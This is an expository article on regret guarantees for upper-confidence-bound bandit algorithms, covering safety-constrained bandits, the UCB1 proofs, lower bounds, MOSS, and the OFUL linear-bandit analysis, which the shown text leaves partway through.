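# Regret guarantees for UCB algorithms under safety constraints

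## What are regret and safety in a bandit problem?

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a decision-maker chooses repeatedly among options and can judge each one only by the noisy results of choosing it. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", each with its own unknown average payout. Robbins posed the problem in 1952, according to *Regret Bounds for Gaussian-Process Optimization in Large Domains* (2021). *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the original application as the design of medical trials that yield useful data while harming patients as little as possible. Today websites use the same mathematics to pick advertisements, and sellers use it to set prices.

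Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithms are one standard solution to bandit problems. They compute the highest average reward that is plausible for each option given the data so far, then choose the option with the largest value. Researchers have proved limits on how much reward these algorithms can lose while they learn. Safety constraints complicate both the algorithms and the proofs, because trying an option to find out whether it is harmful may cause the harm.

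### Rounds, actions and noise

In a stochastic bandit, an algorithm (the "learner") plays T rounds. In round t it picks an action a_t from a known set and observes a reward equal to that action's mean reward, r(a_t), plus random noise with mean zero. The learner is not given the function r, which stays fixed for the whole run, and does not observe the rewards that other actions would have produced in that round. The set of actions may be finite, such as five headlines, or continuous, such as a range of doses.

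Proofs need some limit on the noise, and they usually assume it is sub-Gaussian, which means roughly that extreme values are no more likely than under a normal distribution. Formally, mean-zero noise η is 1-sub-Gaussian if the expectation of exp(λη) is at most exp(λ²/2) for every real number λ. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) gives two examples, normal noise with variance at most 1 and any mean-zero noise that stays within an interval of length 2. The condition matters because it makes the average of n independent observations of one action very likely to be within a few multiples of 1/√n of the true mean.

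### Regret and its growth

Regret is the learner's total shortfall against someone who knew the best action from the start. Write r_best for the mean reward of the best allowed action. Then

R(T) = [r_best − r(a_1)] + [r_best − r(a_2)] + … + [r_best − r(a_T)].

The formula uses only mean rewards, so lucky noise doesn't lower a learner's regret. Papers often call this quantity pseudo-regret, to distinguish it from regret computed from realised rewards. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), prefer pseudo-regret because random fluctuations over T rounds are of order √T. In general, this rules out a smaller bound for realised rewards, whereas pseudo-regret can be as small as order log T.

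A learner that starts out ignorant will incur some regret, R(T), over T rounds. If its average loss per round never falls below some fixed positive amount, regret grows in proportion to T. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, count such linear growth as a failure to learn. Regret is sublinear if R(T)/T goes to zero as T grows, and Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, treat this as the minimum requirement for an acceptable algorithm.

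Big-O notation expresses the rate. "Regret is O(√T)" means that for some constant C, regret is at most C√T once T is large enough. A tilde, as in Õ(√T), means that the bound also omits factors of log T. The three rates that matter most in what follows differ widely when T is large.

| Growth of regret | Regret after 1,000,000 rounds | Average loss per round |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| T^(2/3) | 10,000 | 0.01 |
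| T^(1/2) | 1,000 | 0.001 |

The simple "explore-first" plan analysed by Slivkins achieves the middle rate, T^(2/3). It tries each action N times, then plays whichever did best for the rest of the run. For example, there might be two actions with rewards between 0 and 1, a million rounds and N = 10,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, exploration loses at most 10,000 and leaves an error of about 1/√10,000, or 0.01, in each estimate. An error of that size can lead the plan to choose the worse action, which loses another 10,000 over a million rounds. A larger N reduces this second loss but increases the first, so T^(2/3) is the best rate the plan can guarantee. UCB achieves T^(1/2) because it uses the results so far to decide what to explore, and explores actions that look poor less and less.

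The notation hides logarithmic factors, which can be large. The natural logarithm of 1,000,000 is about 13.8, so in the table's setting, regret of exactly √T · log T would be about 13,800, more than the 10,000 given by T^(2/3) alone. A better rate describes long runs and does not establish which of two algorithms loses less in a trial with 500 patients.

### Adding a cost

In the constrained problem, every action also has an unknown mean cost c(a), and the learner knows a threshold τ. An action is safe if c(a) is at most τ. In *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024), each action returns noisy readings of its reward and its cost. One example in the paper is a company that sends notifications through its app, where more notifications may raise engagement but may also drive customers to opt out. A problem can also have several costs. *Doubly-Optimistic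 Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) gives the example of a trial of drug cocktails with a separate limit on the damage to each system of the body, such as the drop in a heart-function or liver-function score.

Amani and colleagues use a slightly more unusual set-up, motivated by power grids, in which the learner never observes the cost. It can still learn which actions are safe because the cost depends on the same unknown parameters as the losses, which it does observe.

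A small example shows most of the difficulties. A doctor treats one patient per round and chooses a dose x between 0 and 1. The mean benefit is θx and the mean harm is μx, with θ = 1 and μ = 0.8, but the doctor knows neither θ nor μ. A dose is safe if its mean harm is at most τ = 0.4. Since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, the best safe dose is 0.5, and its mean benefit is 0.5.

Regret in a constrained problem compares the learner's actions with this best safe action. If the benchmark were instead the full dose of 1, which has twice the benefit, a doctor who always gave the best safe dose would fall short by 0.5 with every patient, and regret would grow linearly. Regret against the best safe action measures the benefit lost by not knowing what is safe, and excludes the benefit lost to the limit itself. It can also be negative, because each full dose lowers the sum by 0.5. A low regret therefore means little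 unless we also know how often the learner broke the constraint.

The doctor needs some prior knowledge to treat the first patient safely, before any data have come in. Pacchiano and colleagues assume a starting action that the learner knows in advance to be safe, and they call it absolutely necessary if the constraint is to hold from the first round. Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, likewise hold that zero violation is achievable only with such an action. Often it is current practice, such as the policy a company already runs.

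A starting action can also be derived from a bound on the unknown parameters, as Amani and colleagues do. Suppose the doctor knows that μ is at most 1. Then a dose of 0.4 has a mean harm of at most 0.4, so it is safe from the start. Its true mean harm is only 0.32, but the doctor cannot know that yet. Always giving 0.4 would be safe, but it would lose 0.1 per patient, which is linear regret. To avoid that, the doctor has to raise the dose towards 0.5 without exceeding it.

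*Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) presents its algorithm as needing no prior safe action, which is true only in the narrow sense that the prior knowledge comes from the model's assumptions instead. The model assumes that a dose of zero has zero cost, and known bounds on the parameters then give a range of safe positive doses for the first round, much as in the example.

### Four meanings of "safe"

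Suppose the doctor now alternates between doses of 0.7 and 0.3. The mean harms are 0.56 and 0.24, which average exactly 0.4. The benefits average 0.5, so the regret is zero after any even number of rounds. The literature contains at least four answers to the question of whether this schedule is safe.

Under a round-wise constraint it is unsafe, since every patient on 0.7 is over the limit. The constraint requires c(a_t) ≤ τ in every round. A learner with noisy data cannot be certain of meeting this requirement, so the guarantee is that no action in the run is unsafe with probability at least 1 − δ, for some small δ fixed in advance. Here δ bounds the probability of any overdose during the run, so it does not permit overdosing a fraction δ of the patients.

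A weaker requirement is that total violation, the sum of the excess c(a_t) − τ over the rounds in which it is positive, grow sublinearly. The alternating schedule fails this too, because it exceeds the threshold by 0.16 in every second round, for a total of 80,000 after a million rounds. If rounds below the threshold earned credit, the sum would be zero, because each cautious dose would cancel the excess from the reckless one before it. Gangrade and Saligrama describe this as "banking" safety and spending it later. Allowing such credit suits budgets of money or inventory, the usual subject of the literature on bandits with knapsacks, but Chen and colleagues reject it for settings where safety is critical. Both papers also count only positive shortfalls in regret, so an unsafe dose with a high benefit cannot cancel a poor one. This restriction makes no difference for a learner that never leaves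 the safe set.

Chen and colleagues defend the soft version by arguing that crossing a real limit rarely makes a sudden difference. A patient whose liver score drops slightly more than the protocol permits, for example, is in practically the same condition as one just inside the limit. That is reasonable for small excesses, but total violation does not distinguish small excesses from large ones. The total is 400 whether a thousand patients on the full dose are each 0.4 over the limit or a million patients are each 0.0004 over.

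Pacchiano and colleagues also study safety on average over the learner's own randomisation. The learner chooses a probability distribution over actions in each round, and the mean cost under that distribution must not exceed τ. If the doctor tosses a fair coin for each patient to decide between 0.7 and 0.3, the expected harm before each toss is 0.4, so the constraint holds in every round. About half the patients still get a dose that the round-wise constraint forbids. Pacchiano and colleagues justify the relaxation by arguing that the strict version often makes a learner overly conservative.

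The benchmark also changes, because regret is now measured against the best distribution. This makes no difference in the dose example, but it does when the only options are a placebo with no benefit or harm and a drug with a benefit of 1 and a harm of 0.8. The best safe single action is the placebo, with a benefit of 0, while a coin toss between the two has an expected benefit of 0.5 and an expected harm of 0.4. Equal regret under the two definitions can therefore mean very different results for patients.

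The remaining meaning of safety concerns reward, with no separate cost. Wu and colleagues use the example of a fictional company, Zonlex, which wants to experiment with its web page but cannot afford to be more than 10% below its usual revenue at any point. After every round t, the sum of mean rewards so far must be at least (1 − α) times what a default action would have earned, with α = 0.1 for Zonlex. Here the learner relies on surplus reward from earlier rounds to offset later shortfalls. Let a dose of 0.4 be the default and α again be 0.1, so that the running total of benefit must be at least 0.36 per patient. The alternating schedule passes if it starts with 0.7, since the total never falls below this requirement, but fails with the first patient if it starts with 0.3. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2019) has a stricter variant without this credit, which requires the expected reward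 to stay above a threshold in every round. Its structure is much closer to the round-wise constraint, with a floor under reward in place of a ceiling on cost.

### Mean harm and the harm to one patient

In most of this literature, the probability in "safe with high probability" refers to whether the learner's estimates mislead it about the mean cost of an action, not to the outcome for a particular patient. At the dose of 0.5, the mean harm is exactly 0.4. If the noise is symmetric and continuous, half of all patients on that dose have a measured harm above 0.4, but the guarantee still holds. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this by using the term "pseudo-constraints", by analogy with pseudo-regret.

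Dragazis and Pacchiano instead require that, for each patient, the observed harm stays within τ with probability at least 1 − δ. In their model the noise grows with the dose, so a smaller dose reduces both the mean harm and its spread. A dose x meets the requirement if x · (μ + κ√(2 log(1/δ))) is at most τ, where κ measures the size of the noise. With κ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 in the running example, the largest allowed dose falls from 0.5 to about 0.38.

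In their simulations, which ran for 10,000 rounds on synthetic data, a method that constrained only the expected cost exceeded the threshold in about 13% to 24% of rounds, depending on τ, compared with 0.02% for their own method. The first method was never meant to control single outcomes, so its higher rate reflects the limits of the usual guarantee rather than a defect in the algorithm. The stricter guarantee, which covers single outcomes, assumes that noise decreases as the dose decreases. If measured harm varied by the same large amount at every dose, even a dose of zero might fail to meet the guarantee.

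Their regret bound does not depend on δ, but it leaves out the benefit lost to the extra protection, because their benchmark has to obey the same stricter rule. In the example, regret would be measured against a dose of 0.38, so it would not count the benefit that patients forgo between 0.38 and 0.5.

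## Why does UCB have square-root regret with finitely many arms?

Without a safety constraint, the learner may choose any action and only has to find the one with the highest mean reward. Suppose there are K actions, usually called arms, and every reward lies between 0 and 1. For example, a news site might have K = 10 headlines for the same story and show one to each visitor, with a reward of 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) gives the standard algorithm, UCB1.

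### From Lai and Robbins to UCB1

Before the UCB algorithm existed, Lai and Robbins (1985) used upper confidence bounds in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* to decide when to try an apparently inferior arm again. According to *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), they put the term in quotation marks because the bound changes with time and so is not the ordinary upper end of a confidence interval.

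Their rule picked a "leader", the arm with the highest estimated mean among those that already had a fixed share of the plays. It then compared the leader with the next arm in rotation, and played that arm only if its upper confidence bound was at least as high as the leader's estimated mean. Lai dropped the leader in 1987. According to *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), his policy was the first to compute one upper confidence number, or index, for each arm and play the arm with the largest.

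Lai and Robbins' bounds were generally hard to compute because they relied on the entire sequence of rewards from an arm. In 1995, Agrawal found simpler bounds that needed only the arm's total reward. UCB1 is a variant of Agrawal's method. Auer and colleagues proved a guarantee for it that holds after any number of rounds T, whereas earlier results described only the limit as T goes to infinity.

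UCB1 first plays each arm once. From then on it gives each arm the index

average reward so far + √(2 ln T / n),

where n is the number of times it has played that arm, and it plays the arm with the largest index. The second term is the confidence width. The original version has the current round t in place of T, so it does not need to know in advance how long the run will last. The version with T, which Slivkins uses, has a simpler proof.

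Suppose the site expects 1,000,000 visitors. It has shown headline A 10,000 times with an average of 0.50, and headline B 400 times with an average of 0.35. The widths are about 0.053 and 0.263, so the indices are 0.553 for A and 0.613 for B. UCB1 shows B next, although its average is lower, because 400 views are too few to rule out that B is better. If B's average stays at 0.35, its index drops below A's after about 270 more views, and UCB1 returns to A.

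### Why the widths have this form

Hoeffding's inequality says that the average of n independent rewards between 0 and 1 exceeds the true mean by w or more with probability at most exp(−2nw²). The same bound applies to falling short by w or more. With UCB1's width, w² = 2 ln T / n, so the n cancels and each probability is at most exp(−4 ln T) = 1/T⁴, however many times the algorithm has played the arm.

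Hoeffding's inequality assumes a fixed number of plays, but the learner decides how often to play an arm after seeing some of its rewards. In an example from Slivkins, an algorithm plays an arm in rounds 1 and 2, then plays it again in round 3 only if both rewards were 0.

His proof avoids the problem by giving each arm an imaginary tape with T independent rewards already written on it. The jth play of the arm reads the jth cell. The average of the first j cells always involves exactly j independent rewards, so the inequality applies to each j separately. With K arms, T possible values of j and two directions in which an average can stray, the probability that any interval ever fails is at most 2KT/T⁴. If K is at most T, this is no more than 2/T², or at most two in a trillion for a million rounds.

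### From widths to regret

Now suppose that every interval does contain its true mean. Let a be the arm that UCB1 chooses in some round, after n earlier plays of that arm. Then

r_best ≤ index of the best arm ≤ index of a ≤ r(a) + 2√(2 ln T / n).

The first inequality holds because the best arm's mean lies inside its interval. The second holds because UCB1 chose a, the arm with the largest index. The third holds because a's average is at most one width above its true mean, and the index adds one more width. So the loss in this round, r_best − r(a), is at most twice a's confidence width.

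Optimism controls regret because a poor arm can have the largest index only while its confidence interval is wide, and the interval narrows each time UCB1 plays the arm. The proof needs no separate argument that the algorithm explores enough.

Since the widths shrink as 1/√n, adding up the losses from one arm involves the sum 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√n, which is less than 2√n. (For n = 10,000, the sum is about 198.5 and the bound is 200.) The first play of an arm loses at most 1, so the total loss from n plays of an arm is at most 1 + 4√(2 ln T) · √n.

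The play counts of the K arms add up to T, and the sum of their square roots is largest when the counts are equal. Each count is then T/K, and the sum is K · √(T/K) = √(KT). Total regret is therefore at most

K + 4√(2KT ln T).

The main constant can be halved because an arm's reward gap, its shortfall against the best arm, is the same each time the algorithm plays it. The last play gives the tightest limit on that gap, and this limit applies to the earlier plays too. The regret bound becomes K + 2√(2KT ln T), and *Achieving Fairness in Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem* (2019) derives the same main term for UCB1. The rare case in which an interval fails adds at most 2/T to the expected regret, because it has probability at most 2/T² and causes a loss of at most T.

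For ten headlines and a million visitors, √(KT) is about 3,162 and 2√(2 ln T) is about 10.5. The bound is about 33,255 clicks, an average loss of 0.033 clicks per visitor. Other proofs give different constants. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024) quotes a textbook theorem by Lattimore and Szepesvári whose main term is 8√(KT ln T), or about 94,000 clicks here. The two bounds have the same rate, and neither is an estimate of the site's actual loss.

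### A second bound, and why the two agree

The same inequality also limits how often UCB1 plays a poor arm. Let Δ be the arm's reward gap. UCB1 can choose the arm only while Δ is at most 2√(2 ln T / n), which means that n is at most 8 ln T / Δ². With Δ = 0.1 and a million rounds, this allows about 11,000 plays. Each play loses Δ, so the arm loses about 8 ln T / Δ in total. The full theorem of Auer and colleagues states that expected regret is at most

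8 ln T · (sum of 1/Δ over the suboptimal arms) + (1 + π²/3) · (sum of all the gaps).

The second term is at most about 4.3 per arm, and the first grows only with the logarithm of T. Doubling the run from one million to two million rounds raises the limit for an arm with a gap of 0.1 by about 55 clicks.

Logarithmic growth is far slower than √T, but the logarithmic bound also divides by the gap Δ, so it doesn't show that the first bound was loose or that the square-root benchmark can be beaten. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* notes that the logarithmic bound becomes vacuous as the gap goes to zero. But if every poor arm is worse by Δ, a learner can lose at most ΔT in T rounds, even if it never plays the best arm.

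Both expressions are upper limits. Han, Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits*, derived a formula for the regret UCB1 actually incurs when the noise is normal. UCB1 always plays the arm with the highest index, and playing an arm tends to lower its index, so the indices end up nearly equal. Since the play counts must also add up to T, this determines how often UCB1 plays each arm. With one best headline and nine that are worse by 0.1, the best gets about 977,600 views and a width of 0.005. The others get about 2,490 views each and a width of 0.105, and the extra 0.1 of width makes up for their lower means. The regret is 9 × 2,490 × 0.1, or about 2,240.

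The table repeats the calculation for other gaps, with ten arms, a million rounds and the same gap for all nine poorer arms.

| Reward gap Δ | Logarithmic limit, 72 ln T / Δ | Trivial limit, ΔT | Regret from the formula of Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3,316 | 300,000 | about 800 |
| 0.1 | 9,947 | 100,000 | about 2,240 |
| 0.032 | 31,085 | 32,000 | about 5,570 |
| 0.01 | 99,472 | 10,000 | about 6,740 |
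| 0.001 | 994,716 | 1,000 | about 890 |

Regret is low at both ends of the table because UCB1 soon stops playing the poor arms when the gap is large, and each play of them adds little regret when the gap is tiny. The two limits meet at about 31,500, when the gap is about 0.0315. This is close to the worst-case bound, which holds whatever the gaps are.

In general, the logarithmic limit equals ΔT at Δ = √(8(K − 1) ln T / T), which shrinks as T grows. With ten headlines, this gap is about 0.26 for 10,000 visitors and 0.0036 for 100 million. Regret for any fixed set of headlines eventually grows like log T, but for any fixed T, some sets have gaps so small that the logarithmic limit is still larger than ΔT. With ten headlines and gaps of 0.01, it falls below ΔT only after nearly 12 million visitors.

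Lai and Robbins proved that logarithmic regret growth is unavoidable on a fixed problem for any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T on every problem. Some such condition is necessary because an algorithm that always plays arm 1 has no regret when arm 1 is best.

Such an algorithm must, in the limit, play a suboptimal arm at least ln T / D times, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that arm's rewards and the best arm's. D measures how quickly the two arms can be distinguished from data. For arms that pay 0 or 1, D is at least 2Δ², so UCB1's upper bound of 8 ln T / Δ² plays is at least 16 times Lai and Robbins' minimum. Auer and colleagues brought the leading constant close to 1/(2Δ²) with UCB2, a more complicated algorithm that plays arms in increasingly long blocks.

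Lai and Robbins' formula is asymptotically exact but can be inaccurate in a run of ordinary length. Han and colleagues showed that it gives UCB1's true regret only when every gap is well above the order of σ√(K ln T / T), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Without the factor σ, this threshold is about 0.012 for ten arms and a million rounds, which is larger than many real differences in click rate.

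### Why no algorithm can beat the square root

No algorithm can guarantee a worst-case regret of T^(1/3), for example, though the bound for UCB1 doesn't show this. Two arms are enough to show why. The argument here is a simplified version of Slivkins's.

In Problem 1, arm 1 gives reward 1 with probability (1 + ε)/2 and arm 2 gives reward 1 with probability 1/2. Problem 2 swaps the two probabilities. The reward gap is ε/2 in both, and the algorithm has no prior information about which problem it faces. We choose ε small enough that T rounds of data cannot reliably distinguish the problems, but large enough that guessing wrong causes large regret.

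The Kullback–Leibler divergence between a fair coin and a coin with bias ε/2 is at most 2ε² per toss, and divergences add over independent tosses. The divergence between the two problems is therefore at most 4Tε² for a table of T rewards for each arm, which contains everything the algorithm could see. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities of any event under the two problems differ by at most the square root of half the divergence, which is at most ε√(2T).

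Let ε = 1/(4√T), so that this difference is at most 0.354. If the algorithm plays arm 1 in a particular round with probability p in Problem 1, it does so with probability at least p − 0.354 in Problem 2. The wrong choice is arm 2 in Problem 1 and arm 1 in Problem 2, so the probabilities of a mistake in the two problems add up to at least (1 − p) + (p − 0.354) = 0.646.

Each mistake adds ε/2, or 1/(8√T), to the regret. Over T rounds, the expected regrets in the two problems add up to at least 0.646 · √T/8, or about 0.08√T, so at least one of them is 0.04√T or more. This lower bound is only 40 clicks for a million rounds, but it applies to every algorithm and grows as √T.

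A different choice of ε would weaken the argument. If the gap between the arms were much smaller than 1/√T, the algorithm still couldn't reliably tell them apart, but its mistakes would add little regret. If the gap were much larger, each mistake would add more regret, but the algorithm could identify the better arm early in the run.

With K arms, the algorithm has to divide its T plays among more candidates. If every arm gives reward 1 with probability 1/2, at least two-thirds of the arms get no more than 3T/K plays on average, since otherwise the total would exceed T. Some of these arms could be better by a small multiple of √(K/T) without changing the data enough for the algorithm to detect the difference reliably. Failing to play such an arm in a constant fraction of rounds adds regret proportional to T · √(K/T) = √(KT).

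Slivkins credits this lower bound to *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002). *Minimax policies for adversarial and stochastic bandits* (Audibert and Bubeck) restates an explicit version, √(KT)/20, which is about 158 clicks for the news site. Most of the difference between 158 and 33,255 comes from constants. Ignoring constants, UCB1's bound exceeds the lower bound only by a factor of √(ln T), about 3.7 for a million rounds. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the worst-case performance of optimism as essentially optimal.

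### Removing the logarithm

Han and colleagues showed that UCB1's worst-case regret exceeds the best achievable rate by a logarithmic factor, so removing that factor requires a different algorithm, not just a sharper proof.

In 2009 Audibert and Bubeck supplied one, called MOSS (Minimax Optimal Strategy in the Stochastic case). It works like UCB1 but has the width

√(max(ln(T / (Kn)), 0) / n).

For the news site, a headline with 100 views gets a width of 0.26 under MOSS and 0.53 under UCB1. After 10,000 views the widths are 0.015 and 0.053. Once a headline has had T/K = 100,000 views, its width under MOSS is zero, so MOSS uses the plain average.

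MOSS can use these narrower intervals because it allows a higher chance of error where errors add little regret. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that an average differs from the true mean by more than the MOSS width in a given direction is at most (Kn/T)². This bound is one in a million after 100 views and one in a hundred after 10,000. After 10,000 views, the width is only 0.015, so an error of that size would lose about 15,000 clicks even if it led to the wrong choice for the rest of the run. A one-in-a-hundred chance of that loss adds about 150 to expected regret. UCB1 gives every interval the same chance of failure, 1/T⁴, however much regret the failure would add.

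The regret of MOSS is at most 49√(KT) for any reward distributions between 0 and 1. This bound grows more slowly with T than UCB1's but is larger at this scale, at about 155,000 clicks. *KL-UCB-switch* (2018) contains a simpler proof with the bound (K − 1) + 17√(KT), or about 53,800. Even this bound is smaller than UCB1's 2√(2KT ln T) only when T exceeds about 5 × 10¹⁵. Audibert and Bubeck report that careful tuning would reduce the constant to 5.7, and so the bound to about 18,000, but they do not include the proof.

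MOSS also has a drawback on easier problems. Its gap-dependent bound has an additional factor of K, and Audibert and Bubeck expected UCB1 to do better when the gaps are fixed and T is very large. *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) reports that on some problems the regret of MOSS grows like K ln T divided by the smallest gap. Suppose there are ten headlines, of which one is worse than the best by 0.01 and eight by 0.5. UCB1's logarithmic bound depends on the sum of 1/Δ, which is 116, while K divided by the smallest gap is 1,000. Lattimore attributes this to MOSS exploring only enough for the worst case, so that it sometimes incurs worst-case regret on a problem where a more cautious algorithm would have less regret. Later algorithms avoid this trade-off. For example, KL-UCB-switch is optimal both in the worst case and asymptotically on each fixed problem.

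### What the benchmark leaves out

The square-root benchmark is a guarantee for the hardest problem at each T, so it is a poor guide to which algorithm will do best on a given problem. Auer and colleagues compared several algorithms on seven sets of arms with rewards of 0 or 1, using 100 runs of 100,000 plays for each. A variant called UCB1-Tuned, which narrows the width when an arm's rewards vary little, did substantially better than UCB1 in essentially every experiment, but they could not prove a regret bound for it. The best results usually came from a simpler method that plays a random arm with a gradually decreasing probability, but only after they had tuned it to each problem. Its performance fell rapidly when it was poorly tuned. UCB1 does not need to know the gaps, and its guarantee also covers untested problems.

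Regret also depends on K, the number of arms. UCB1 learns about each headline only from that headline's own views, so it has to try all of them. If there are as many arms as rounds, the √(KT) bound equals T and guarantees nothing useful. A doctor who can choose any dose between 0 and 1 has infinitely many arms, and can learn efficiently only if the result of one dose is informative about other doses, as it is when benefit is proportional to dose.

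## How does the guarantee extend to infinitely many actions with linear rewards?

With infinitely many arms, UCB1 can never finish trying each arm once, and almost every confidence interval stays as wide as it started. Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis (2008), in *Linearly Parameterized Bandits*, point out that such methods are impractical even when the number of arms is finite but large.

The linear model links the actions, so that the result of one can be informative about others. Each action is a vector of d known numbers, a = (x₁, …, x_d), and its mean reward is

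r(a) = θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d,

or ⟨a, θ⟩ for short. The vector θ is unknown, but it is the same for every action. If a shop is choosing which product to offer, the known numbers might be each product's price and popularity, and θ contains the weight of each characteristic in sales. The learner has only d numbers to find out, however many products there are.

The K-armed problem is a special case with d = K. Arm 1 is the vector (1, 0, …, 0), arm 2 is (0, 1, 0, …, 0), and so on, so playing one arm gives no information about the rest. A single drug whose benefit is proportional to its dose has d = 1. For this case, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis cite a result by Mersereau and colleagues. Under certain assumptions, regret averaged over a prior distribution for θ grows only like log T, even if the learner always plays the action that currently looks best. With two or more unknowns, playing an action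 can give information about some actions but not others, so the learner has to explore deliberately.

### The confidence ellipsoid

*Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) introduced the standard algorithm, OFUL, short for "optimism in the face of uncertainty linear bandit algorithm". In each round, OFUL estimates θ, builds a region around the estimate that contains θ with high probability, and plays the action whose largest possible reward over that region is highest.

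The estimate comes from regularised least squares. It is the vector that minimises the squared errors in predicting past rewards, plus a penalty of λ times the squared length of the vector. If y_s is the reward observed in round s, the estimate at the start of round t is

θ̂_t = V_t⁻¹(y_1 a_1 + … + y_{t−1} a_{t−1}), with V_t = λI + a_1 a_1ᵀ + … + a_{t−1} a_{t−1}ᵀ.

The d × d data matrix V_t records how much the learner has explored in each direction. The penalty makes V_t invertible before there are any data and pulls the estimate towards zero.

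The error in θ̂_t comes partly from the penalty and partly from noise. The noise part is harder to bound because the learner's actions depend on earlier noise. Imagining a tape of rewards for each arm solved this problem for finitely many arms, but a learner with infinitely many actions may never play the same one twice. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues list three earlier papers with mistakes caused by overlooking this dependence.

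Their own solution works with the noise sum N_t = η_1 a_1 + … + η_{t−1} a_{t−1}, where η_s is the noise in round s. Suppose first that the noise is 1-sub-Gaussian, and fix any vector u. Then

exp(⟨u, N_t⟩ − ½⟨u, a_1⟩² − … − ½⟨u, a_{t−1}⟩²)

has an expected value of at most 1, whatever rule the learner uses to pick actions from past results. Each round multiplies the expression by a factor whose expected value, given the past, is at most 1 by the definition of sub-Gaussian noise. Averaging over a normally distributed u with mean zero and covariance I/λ turns the expression into

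√(λ^d / det V_t) · exp(½ N_tᵀ V_t⁻¹ N_t),

which therefore also has an expected value of at most 1. By Markov's inequality it exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ, and taking logarithms gives a bound on N_tᵀ V_t⁻¹ N_t. The same reasoning applies if the run stops at the first round in which this bound fails, so the probability that it ever fails is also at most δ.

Now let the noise be R-sub-Gaussian, which for normal noise means a standard deviation of at most R, and let θ have length at most S. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true θ satisfies

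(θ − θ̂_t)ᵀ V_t (θ − θ̂_t) ≤ β_t² in every round, where β_t = R√(2 ln(1/δ) + ln(det V_t / λ^d)) + √λ · S.

The vectors that satisfy this inequality form an ellipsoid centred on θ̂_t. It is narrow in directions that the learner has explored heavily and wide in the others. The last term of the radius β_t accounts for the bias that the penalty introduces into θ̂_t.

### Widths and the optimistic choice

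The ellipsoid gives a confidence interval for every action at once. For any a, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the estimated reward ⟨a, θ̂_t⟩ differs from r(a) by at most

β_t · w_t(a), with w_t(a) = √(aᵀ V_t⁻¹ a).

The confidence width at a is β_t w_t(a), where w_t(a) is the unscaled width. The unscaled width is the length of a as measured by the inverse of the data matrix V_t. In the K-armed case, V_t is diagonal and the entry for an arm played n times is λ + n. The arm's unscaled width is then 1/√(λ + n), which shrinks at the same rate as the width in UCB1.

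OFUL finds the action a and the vector in the ellipsoid that together give the largest predicted reward, then plays a. For a given a, the most favourable vector predicts a reward of ⟨a, θ̂_t⟩ + β_t w_t(a). OFUL therefore follows the usual UCB rule with a different formula for the width. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (2021) gives the algorithm in this form, but with twice the width.

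Suppose a doctor combines two drugs (d = 2), and benefit is linear in the two amounts with θ = (0.8, 0.5), which the doctor does not know. The doctor considers treatments A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8), whose true mean benefits are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.88. Let the noise have standard deviation 0.1, with λ = 1, S = 1 and δ = 0.05. The formula for β_t then gives values between 1.24 and 1.28 in the first four rounds, which we round up to 1.3. All three treatments have the same index in round 1, so the doctor chooses arbitrarily and starts with A.

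| Round | Estimate of θ | Index of A | Index of B | Index of C | Played | Unscaled width there | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 | A | 1.00 | 0.9 |
| 2 | (0.45, 0) | 1.37 | 1.30 | 1.45 | C | 0.91 | 0.8 |
| 3 | (0.54, 0.23) | 1.41 | 1.28 | 1.38 | A | 0.67 | 0.7 |
| 4 | (0.59, 0.22) | 1.31 | 1.26 | 1.38 | C | 0.66 | – |

The first reward is 0.9, but the estimate for drug 1 is only 0.45 because the penalty acts like one earlier observation of zero. In round 2, treatment C has the largest index because it contains some of drug 1, which has done well, and some of drug 2, which the doctor knows nothing about.

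By round 4, the unscaled width at B has fallen from 1 to 0.80 because C contains drug 2, even though no patient has received B. The doctor could also consider mixtures outside the list. The mixture (0.8, 0.6) has an unscaled width of 0.58, which is smaller than the width at C, even though C has been tried once and the mixture never has.

### From widths to regret

The proof begins as it did for UCB1. Suppose that θ is in the ellipsoid in every round. OFUL picks the action a_t and the vector θ̃_t in the ellipsoid that together maximize the predicted reward. It could have picked the best action and θ, so r_best is at most ⟨a_t, θ̃_t⟩, and the loss in round t is at most ⟨a_t, θ̃_t − θ⟩. Since θ̃_t and θ are both in the ellipsoid, ⟨a_t, θ̃_t⟩ and ⟨a_t, θ⟩ are each within one confidence width, β_t w_t(a_t), of the estimated reward for a_t. The loss is therefore at most 2β_t w_t(a_t).

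UCB1's regret bound then followed from counting the plays of each arm. Here the elliptical potential lemma takes the place of counting. It starts from an identity for determinants:

det V_{t+1} = det V_t · (1 + w_t(a_t)²).

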